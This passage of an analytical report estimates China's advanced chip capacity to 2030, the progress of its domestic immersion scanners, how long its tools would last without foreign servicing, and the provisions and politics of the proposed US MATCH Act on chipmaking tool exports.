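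| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of 2026 (wspm) | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | Nikkei's upper limit, the midpoint, SemiAnalysis' forecast |
| Normal yearly expansion (wspm) | 15,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | SemiAnalysis for 2026 and 2027, midpoint of Goldman's range |
| Backlog of delivered tools (years) | 0 | 1 | 2 | assumption based on Zhao's remarks |
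| Pace with Chinese tools only | 14% | 25% | 50% | 中财网's overall share, share in metrology, rule for new capacity |
| Mature capacity given up (wspm) | 0 | 60,000 | 120,000 | assumption, up to a quarter of SMIC's total |

The high case is deliberately generous. A normal expansion of 40,000 wspm a year equals SMIC's entire planned increase for 2026, at all nodes. The results below spread the loss of mature capacity evenly over the four years:

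| End of year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 22,000 | 62,500 | 105,000 |
| 2028 | 24,000 | 70,000 | 150,000 |
| 2029 | 26,000 | 77,500 | 175,000 |
| 2030 | 28,000 | 85,000 | 200,000 |
| 2030, if imports continued | 80,000 | 130,000 | 240,000 |

These figures are illustrative and shouldn't be quoted as forecasts, because two of the five inputs are assumptions and a share of spending is a crude proxy for the pace of construction. The pattern of growth is more informative than the totals. In the middle case, capacity grows by 22,500 wspm in 2027 and then by only 7,500 a year, because fast growth lasts only as long as the backlog. Even the high case falls far short of the 600,000 wspm that some of Nikkei's sources described as Beijing's goal for 2030.

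The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values:

| Input changed | 2030 result with its low value | 2030 result with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal yearly expansion | 76,000 | 120,000 |
| Capacity at the end of 2026 | 65,000 | 105,000 |
| Backlog of delivered tools | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Pace with Chinese tools only | 78,000 | 100,000 |
| Mature capacity given up | 75,000 | 95,000 |

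The normal yearly expansion has the largest effect on the result because it determines both the size of the backlog and the pace afterwards. Today's capacity matters nearly as much, so the disagreement between Nikkei and SemiAnalysis about it affects the result almost as much as anything China does after the cut-off.

The number of working chips depends on yield at least as much as on the number of wafers. In the middle case, the number of wafers roughly doubles by 2030. If SMIC also met Goldman's yield forecast, the number of working chips would rise more than fourfold. Accelerator output would rise less if memory remained scarce.

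### When scanners would run short

The model doesn't limit the number of scanners because China has enough for all three cases. At 34 passes per wafer, the middle case needs about 24 immersion scanners in 2030, and the high case needs 57. If every wafer were 5nm-class and took 80 passes, the high case would need 135. China has 250 to 350, though their owners would have to release some from other work. The high case would also need almost 30 scanners accurate enough for the hardest layers.

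Moving a few dozen existing scanners would be enough to double China's advanced chip capacity, if the rest of the line were available. This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's statement that China can't expand 7nm production without either better domestic DUV machines or imports under Dutch control. That statement would be true if every existing scanner were fully occupied and couldn't be moved.

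Memory production could change this, because China's DRAM makers would need 118 to 236 scanners if they reached 1.4 million wspm by the end of 2030. A high case made up entirely of 5nm-class chips would need another 135, bringing the total to 253 to 371 before counting any 28nm production. Chinese-made scanners would then be valuable even if they were too inaccurate for 7nm-class chips, because they could handle easier layers and free ASML's machines for harder ones.

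### Chinese immersion scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* says The Information's sources expected about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027.

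One anonymous source told Reuters that the manufacturer was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023. The company took in engineers from SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment), China's oldest scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025.

Reports conflict on when the first machines were delivered. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) said on 29 July that the first deliveries were planned for later that year. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered all five. On 5 November, 中财网 still reported that about five deliveries were expected in 2026. The machines may have reached the fabs for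 testing but not yet been accepted by the buyers, which would reconcile the three reports.

Yuliangsheng's scanner reportedly prints 28nm-class features in one exposure and could reach 7nm with multipatterning. Any immersion scanner with the standard light source and aperture has the resolution for this. But a fab could use the machine for 7nm-class chips only if its overlay and speed were good enough, and no figures for either have been published. The Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which can make chips only down to 22nm.

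Raaijmakers thinks the first five are probably working prototypes that process a handful of wafers per hour. A commercial machine needs to process about 100, and ASML plans a rate of 330 for the immersion scanners it delivers in 2027, according to *光刻机巨头CEO，发声* (黄, 2026). Twenty Chinese machines would do the work of eight ASML scanners running at 250 wafers per hour if each processed 100, but less than half the work of one if each processed only five.

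Defects are another obstacle. Raaijmakers recalls that the first wafers from ASML's immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects each, partly because of bubbles in the water. ASML took years to solve such problems. One solution was a curtain of carbon dioxide gas that holds the water in place. Chinese engineers can study this method because ASML's patent on it is public.

Most components in these scanners are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, and delays at Chinese suppliers held back production in 2026. The light source is a likely weak point. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing RSLaser's prototype 193nm laser is meant for 65nm and 90nm-class scanners, generations behind what 28nm immersion work requires. A ban on components as well as complete tools could therefore reduce China's output of its own scanners.

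False reports about Chinese chipmaking tools are common. Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* relays a Korean newspaper's claim that SMEE was mass-producing a 10nm-capable immersion scanner, but the newspaper gave no specifications. Asia Times reports that ICSmart, a Chinese trade outlet, dismissed a similar story about SMEE's SSA800 as groundless. CSIS notes that Chinese companies, universities and local governments exaggerate their progress because good news helps them win funding and attention from Beijing.

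SMEE's latest products are two dry scanners, one using 248nm light and the other i-line, the oldest type still in wide use. It exhibited models of both at a Shanghai trade fair in November 2026. The company says that more than 90 percent of their key parts are Chinese and that machines already in fabs run more than 92 percent of the time, according to Tencent News' *重大突破！我国新一代光刻机模型亮相* (2026). It also says the machines in fabs have processed more than ten million wafers. One scanner running at 100 wafers per hour and 50 percent utilisation would take about 23 years to process that many, so a few dozen could have done it in a year. Dry scanners can print an advanced chip's coarser layers, but they can't replace immersion scanners on the dense ones.

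Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October that Chinese lithography companies had not made significant progress and lacked motivation, according to 财新网's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors, but nothing published since contradicts his claim about the lack of progress.

### The 2035 forecast

The AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast asks when Chinese scanners capable of 7nm production will enter large-scale commercial use. That is a much harder test than making a few working chips. The forecast measures how long ASML and the wider industry took to get from a given stage to 7nm production, then adds that time to the date when China reached the same stage. It does this in two ways, each with an early and a late estimate:

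| Comparison | China's starting point | Time added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, early | SMEE founded, 2002 | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7nm production (2018) | 2032 |
| Industry, late | SMEE's first 248nm machine, 2011 | 27 years, from ASML's first 248nm machine (1991) to 2018 | 2038 |
| Product, early | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | 2033 |
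| Product, late | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to 2018 | 2036 |

The midpoints are 2035 and 2034.5, so the median is about 2035. The range of 2032 to 2038 shows how much the answer depends on the chosen dates. It isn't a probability range, and other reasonable choices give answers outside it. For example, ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004, 14 years before TSMC's 7nm production. If Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype is China's equivalent of that scanner, the same gap gives 2039.

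The AI Futures Project presents these dates as a baseline and lists reasons to expect faster progress. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked for ASML and can avoid those that failed. They can take apart ASML's machines, hire its former staff and buy second-hand parts, and China has repeatedly hacked the company. State funding lets each supplier invest without first seeing a way to profit. AI could speed up software, simulation and experiments, though how much is very uncertain.

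ASML's timetable from 2007 to 2018 was also longer because no chipmaker needed 7nm chips for part of that time. China wouldn't face that delay, because demand there already exceeds supply. Huawei and the state also might not wait for a machine that TSMC would consider commercially viable. They have accepted low yields and high costs before, so slow and inaccurate scanners might enter production years earlier than the comparison with ASML suggests.

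Other differences point to a later date. ASML began as part of Philips, could draw on earlier research, and developed its machines with the world's best chipmakers and optics companies. SMEE started with much less, and Chinese fabs have avoided its scanners whenever they could buy ASML's. ASML also beat its competitors, so a forecast based only on its history ignores how often capable companies fall behind. Nikon's immersion scanners, for example, are at least as capable as ASML's and cheaper, according to Raaijmakers, but Nikon has never taken much of the market, partly because fabs struggle to match its machines to ASML's.

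China's own industry leaders are not much more optimistic about this decade. A group of academics and executives proposed aiming for trial operation of a fully Chinese 7nm line, in an article that the AI Futures Project treats as a guide to the five-year plan ending in 2030. Dylan Patel predicts fully Chinese DUV scanners by 2030, but even if he is right, those scanners could still be years from large-scale 7nm production. Before 2030, Chinese scanners are therefore much more likely to help with 28nm chips and easier layers than to expand 7nm-class capacity directly.

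Chinese EUV tools are further away. A prototype completed in Shenzhen in early 2025 produces EUV light but, by the latest account, hasn't printed a wafer. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. Beijing wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but Reuters' sources considered 2030 more realistic. The AI Futures Project's method, applied to EUV, gives a date of 2037 to 2044 for large-scale production.

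### Should sales to the whole country stop?

The main argument for a countrywide ban is that restrictions on particular buyers still let capable tools into China. Fedasiuk and Torres point out that companies not on the US Entity List can legally buy scanners that also work for advanced chips. They want licensing officials to presume denial for every buyer in China, and the rules to depend on a tool's measured performance instead of its declared use. A House committee reached a similar conclusion after finding that other countries' toolmakers had sold to Chinese companies that American toolmakers couldn't supply, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025).

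Some lawmakers want to ban more than scanners. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. lawmakers demand sales ban on chipmaking tools to China* describes a letter in which they ask for a ban on nearly every chipmaking tool except those China can make itself. The exception is sensible, because banning a tool with a good Chinese substitute would cost foreign companies sales without denying China much.

Any ban on scanners needs Dutch cooperation or American pressure. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites a Dutch report from August that Washington was preparing to press the Netherlands for a ban. If diplomacy fails, Fedasiuk and Torres suggest extending US rules on foreign goods made with American technology, since ASML's light sources come from its Californian subsidiary Cymer. They accept that the Netherlands might see this as overreach, that China would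 probably retaliate, and that Chinese companies could try to buy scanners in pieces.

According to Zhang, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act, the pending US bill that includes such a ban, would speed up China's development of technology that competes with ASML's. ASML earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, so it has a financial reason to make this argument even if it is wrong.

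The mechanism is still plausible. A scanner improves when engineers run it in a working fab and fix what goes wrong, and Chinese fabs have had little reason to help while they could buy from ASML. Sales of Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools rose sharply after earlier controls. Dassen's warning also fits Fouquet's remark that Chinese lithography companies lack motivation, because a ban would motivate them.

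But much of the pressure to develop domestic tools already exists. Beijing requires new capacity to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment, and its latest chip investment fund has $47.5 billion, increasingly aimed at lithography and design software. Current controls also largely cut SMIC's advanced fabs off from new immersion scanners. A ban would mainly affect memory and mature-chip makers. A 28nm-class Chinese scanner would be most useful on their lines and would improve fastest there, so a ban could still add pressure even if Beijing's policy stayed the same.

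The disagreement depends largely on how quickly China's own scanner output could grow. China will probably buy about 40 ASML immersion scanners in 2026. Replacing them would take about 100 Chinese machines a year, each running at 100 wafers per hour, which is five times the target for 2027. Unless a ban led to a similar increase in output within a few years, China would have less scanner capacity in 2030 than if imports continued. It might have more in the late 2030s if the ban helped a Chinese scanner industry become competitive sooner.

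A ban limited to scanners would do little to slow advanced logic production before 2030, because China already has enough scanners for even the high scenario. It would constrain memory and 28nm chips first. Slowing 7nm-class production would require banning the other tools as well. China could replace foreign etching and deposition tools soonest. Inspection tools would be harder to replace, so banning those would probably do the most to slow new advanced lines.

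## How long the tools would run without foreign servicing and parts

The scenarios to 2030 assume that foreign companies keep servicing the tools already in China. If they stopped, output would depend on how long the tools could keep running without foreign servicing and parts. No public data supports an estimate of that time, even as a range, but the evidence suggests that output would decline gradually, and sooner on 7nm-class lines than on older ones.

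A single scanner's operating life ends when it fails and nobody can repair it. For a whole fleet, a more useful measure is the time until output of working chips falls by half. The fleet can last much longer than the average scanner, because fabs can keep some machines running with parts taken from others.

### What a scanner needs

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate tools and swap parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter's analysis of the US bill that would ban such work. A scanner's main needs differ in how predictable they are and who can meet them:

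| Item | How it ages | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | electrodes, gas and internal optics wear out with use, on a fairly predictable schedule | Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan |
| Projection lens | degrades slowly over many years | Zeiss of Germany, through ASML |
| Wafer stages | motors, cables and sensors fail at irregular intervals | ASML, or dealers in second-hand parts |
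| Immersion parts | seals and the hood that confines the water wear and collect dirt | ASML; Chinese workshops could probably copy the simpler parts |
| Calibration | drifts constantly | the fab's engineers for routine checks, ASML for deeper adjustments |
| Software | doesn't wear out, but needs fixes and diagnostic tools | ASML |

The laser would probably be the first part of an immersion scanner to need attention, although the lens would be the hardest to replace. The laser fires about 6,000 pulses a second during exposure, or about 63 billion a year if it fires a third of the time. Each pulse slightly erodes the electrodes, so fabs routinely replace laser modules.

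The scanner also depends on its track, which usually comes from Tokyo Electron, so a ban that covered Japanese companies could stop even a scanner in good condition.

### Sudden failures, gradual decline

A worn-out laser or a broken stage motor can suddenly stop a scanner until someone replaces the part. But the scanners in a fab differ in age and wear, so they wouldn't all fail together. Fabs also hold spare parts, which could hide the effect of a ban for months.

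Longer repairs alone would do little harm to advanced logic production. SMIC needs roughly 13 scanners for its 7nm-class capacity of about 45,000 wafer starts per month. If their availability fell from the 97 percent ASML claims to 70 percent, SMIC would need 18. China has 250 to 350 immersion scanners, although most are used to make other chips.

Memory production has less spare scanner capacity than logic, because CXMT alone probably needs 30 to 59 scanners. Losing scanner time would therefore hurt DRAM sooner than logic, although losing accuracy would hurt logic most.

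### Why drifting overlay hurts 7nm-class lines first

Without regular calibration, a scanner's overlay error grows. A 28nm chip tolerates that error much better than a 7nm-class one. The densest wires on a 28nm chip are roughly 90nm apart and need only one exposure, while SMIC's N+3 process leaves a margin of about 5nm on each side of some cuts.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the losses could rise. Suppose variation in the cuts and spacers uses up 2nm of that margin, which leaves 3nm for overlay. Suppose also that overlay errors follow a normal distribution, and that a scanner's quoted overlay is three standard deviations. The last column assumes ten independent cuts, all of which must succeed for the die to work:

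| Overlay error | Chance that one cut fails | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5nm | 0.03% | 99.7% |
| 3.5nm | 1% | 90% |
| 5nm | 7% | 47% |

Doubling the overlay error from 2.5nm to 5nm would therefore ruin about half of the dies. If a 28nm chip leaves 10nm for overlay, the same increase would ruin fewer than one alignment in a hundred million. The real losses depend on margins that SMIC hasn't published, but whatever the margin, yield collapses once the error approaches it.

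A fab could limit the damage by measuring more wafers and re-exposing the bad ones before etching. It could also reserve its best-aligned scanners for the hardest layers and use drifting machines for older chips. SMIC probably has enough scanner time for these measures but may not have enough inspection capacity.

### Earlier withdrawals of service

The best-known case of a sudden collapse is Fujian Jinhua (JHICC), a DRAM start-up that the United States added to the Entity List in October 2018. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and JHICC's Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended joint development. The new fab stopped within months, before reaching mass production.

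JHICC's case is weak evidence about a working fab, because JHICC was still installing tools and learning its process, and it lost its technology partner along with its service engineers. The company also survived, and Epoch AI expects it to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

The October 2022 rules are a better test because they affected fabs already in production. They barred American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing tools at advanced Chinese fabs without a licence, but output didn't collapse. SMIC supplied N+2 processors for a Huawei phone in 2023 and N+3 processors in 2025, and it used 97.3 percent of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

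The loss of American engineers may still have disrupted chipmaking. By June 2024, TrendForce was reporting that frequent equipment failures had slowed production of Huawei's 910B accelerator, but it didn't say which tools had failed or whether the engineers' absence was to blame.

The 2022 case also provides little evidence about scanners. ChinaTalk reports that the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service tools in fabs known to make advanced chips. So although SMIC has managed for four years without much American help on its etching, deposition and inspection tools, it has never had to run its ASML scanners without ASML's support.

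### Limits on American parts

Since October 2022, the US has required a licence to supply advanced Chinese fabs with spare parts or complete machines. The rule should therefore apply to laser modules that Cymer ships from California to SMIC's advanced lines. Modules that Gigaphoton makes in Japan could fall outside the rule, depending on their American content.

Neither company publishes its deliveries to SMIC, so outsiders can't tell whether these lines run on licensed parts, Japanese parts or old stock. ChinaTalk says it is also unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers if the new bill passed. ChinaTalk expects the US administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

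### Engineers and parts from elsewhere

Engineers would be easier to replace than parts. Most of the field engineers who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's tools in China are local hires, and some work for Chinese subcontractors. ChinaTalk argues that these engineers would stay and offer to work for the fabs at higher pay. But the fabs would lose the specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands and elsewhere for certain jobs, and they would lose access to ASML's newest software and diagnostic tools.

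The Financial Times investigation of scanner upgrades found that Chinese fabs already buy second-hand parts and hire independent engineers to install them. ChinaTalk adds that unauthorised suppliers sometimes make parts from leaked designs. Fabs can therefore replace important components, but this trade is not evidence that the repaired scanners stay accurate enough for 7nm-class work.

The cost of servicing is unlikely to stop Chinese fabs from keeping their tools running. ASML earns $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from servicing in China, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch technology site IO+'s summary of a newspaper report. That averages about $0.7 million to $1.1 million a year for each of the 1,400 machines ASML had installed there by the end of 2023. An immersion scanner costs $55 million to $78 million, so a fab could pay several times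 the normal price for servicing and still find it worthwhile.

The laser is the weakest point in these workarounds. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser could replace foreign suppliers, but its prototype is meant for 65nm and 90nm-class scanners. Even if a weaker or less stable laser fitted the machine, it would reduce the scanner's speed or accuracy.

### Taking parts from other scanners

Fabs could also dismantle some scanners for parts to keep others running. Suppose a critical part lasts two years when new and one year when taken from a used scanner. The 13 scanners in SMIC's 7nm-class lines would then use up 13 donor scanners a year, so 100 donors would last almost eight years. If parts wore out twice as fast, the same donors would last less than four years.

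These results rest on assumed tool lifetimes, so they aren't forecasts. They show how much the outcome depends on whether owners give up their machines. Those machines would come from makers of memory and mature chips, whose own output would fall.

This approach would work worst for the most important scanners, SMIC's NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i machines. SMIC has at least nine of them and may need them for its hardest layers. If their most precise parts aren't interchangeable with those of older models, SMIC would have few machines to take replacements from other than these scanners themselves.

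### Why there is no reliable estimate

ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected tools to stop working within a year of a servicing ban. It doesn't name the experts or give failure data, and it concludes that Chinese fabs would not come to a sudden halt. One year might be right for a scanner whose laser fails and can't be replaced. As an estimate for the whole fleet, it leaves out spare parts, local engineers and machines that could be stripped for parts.

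A real estimate would require data that ASML and the fabs keep private:

- how long each module lasts in normal production
- how many spares Chinese fabs hold
- how quickly overlay drifts when ASML's engineers stop adjusting a scanner
- how well scanners perform with unofficial parts

The best evidence would be overlay and downtime records from a scanner that has run for a year or two without ASML's help. Chinese fabs may have such records for machines with unofficial upgrades, but none are public.

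### What the MATCH Act would ban

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make this a practical question, because it would ban selling certain tools anywhere in China and ban supplying or servicing particular companies.

The countrywide part of the bill covers every immersion scanner, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", which would end the distinction between newer and older models that current rules depend on. The bill also names cobalt deposition tools, cryogenic etching tools, and the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM. Officials would add other tools and components that China can't make in volume at comparable quality. Existing fabs owned by companies from outside China and the other listed countries would be exempt.

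The second part covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, and every facility of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, whatever it makes. It also covers Chinese toolmakers and these companies' subsidiaries and partners, so Chinese scanner makers could lose the Japanese components they still need.

The definition of servicing includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. ASML therefore couldn't avoid the ban by advising Chinese engineers over video.

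The United States would first ask its allies to adopt the same rules. If they didn't, it would claim jurisdiction over their tools on the grounds that these contain American parts or depend on American technology. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) follows the same plan but puts more emphasis on incentives for allies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then worked from a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026):

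| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee text, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Servicing covered fabs | licence required, policy of denial | licence required, policy of denial | licence required, no explicit policy of denial |
| Expiry | after five years | none stated | after five years |

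The difference on servicing could matter more than the deadline. Under the committee's text, officials could let ASML continue some maintenance, though one reporting clause may imply the same presumption of denial as for exports. The House versions would lapse after five years, although ChinaTalk describes the bill as nearly permanent and the two chambers' versions as identical in substance.

Either timetable would give Chinese companies eight to ten months to prepare, counting extensions. At this year's rate of about 40 immersion scanners, China could import another 26 to 33 in that time. Spare parts would be cheaper to stockpile than scanners, and more useful if servicing were about to end. The bills mention the risk of stockpiling tools, but their measures against it apply only if officials extend the deadline.

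### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). A few days earlier, Freifeld reported for Reuters that the sponsors had scaled the bill back but kept the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners.

Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual US defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June its House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, proposed adding a version with a 240-day deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). A news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks' office said in July that senior senators planned to include the act in the Senate's defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). Press reports in October and November still described a 150-day deadline for allies, so negotiators may be working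 from the Senate text.

The proposal may fail this year. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad. He said it might miss the defence bill and slip to 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time, but he expected enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

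### The arguments over the bill

China already has hundreds of the most important chipmaking tools. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). A sales ban wouldn't remove the tools China has. Only the servicing ban would affect them, and how quickly is unknown.

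Supporters also argue for fairness, since American companies lost this service business in 2022 while their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept theirs. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) promises to close "servicing and entity-specific loopholes". This is a strong argument for common rules, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be, because the United States could also equalise the rules by letting American companies service the tools again.

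The Dutch government objects mainly to the US deciding what ASML can export. It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

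Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the United States shouldn't set export policy for Dutch companies. The Dutch government is working with Germany, France and the European Commission, and would ask Washington not to apply the proposed restrictions if they became law, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

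ChinaTalk replies that Washington has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan for years, and that both countries have implicitly accepted some American jurisdiction over banned tools. It also describes a precedent that favours the Dutch. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that allies would resist less this time, because the bill threatens particular companies' profits rather than a country's energy supply.

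ASML has the most to lose from the ban, with up to $9 billion of Chinese sales at risk, according to IO+. Under decrees that China adopted this year, a foreign company risks severe punishment if it drops a contract because of another country's sanctions, so ASML could be penalised in China for obeying the ban. This legal conflict has no bearing on whether the ban would slow Chinese chipmaking.

ASML argues that a ban would speed up Chinese competition. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and co-sponsored the bill, expects Beijing to use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market. Both expect Chinese rivals to emerge but disagree about whether continued sales and servicing delay or help them. Servicing probably does both, because it reduces the need for Chinese parts but also trains local engineers who could later make or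 install them.

Chinese commentators play down the threat. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, expects Chinese lithography tools to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030, Zhang reports. The analyst Ma Jihua says restrictions haven't stopped Chinese companies from advancing in mature chips and replacing foreign equipment. Ma is right, but mature chips are the easier part of the problem, and those companies made that progress while ASML was still maintaining their scanners. If Xiang is right, Chinese tools could help sustain 28nm lines. They are less likely to help with 7nm-class production, because nobody has shown a Chinese scanner with adequate speed and overlay for it.
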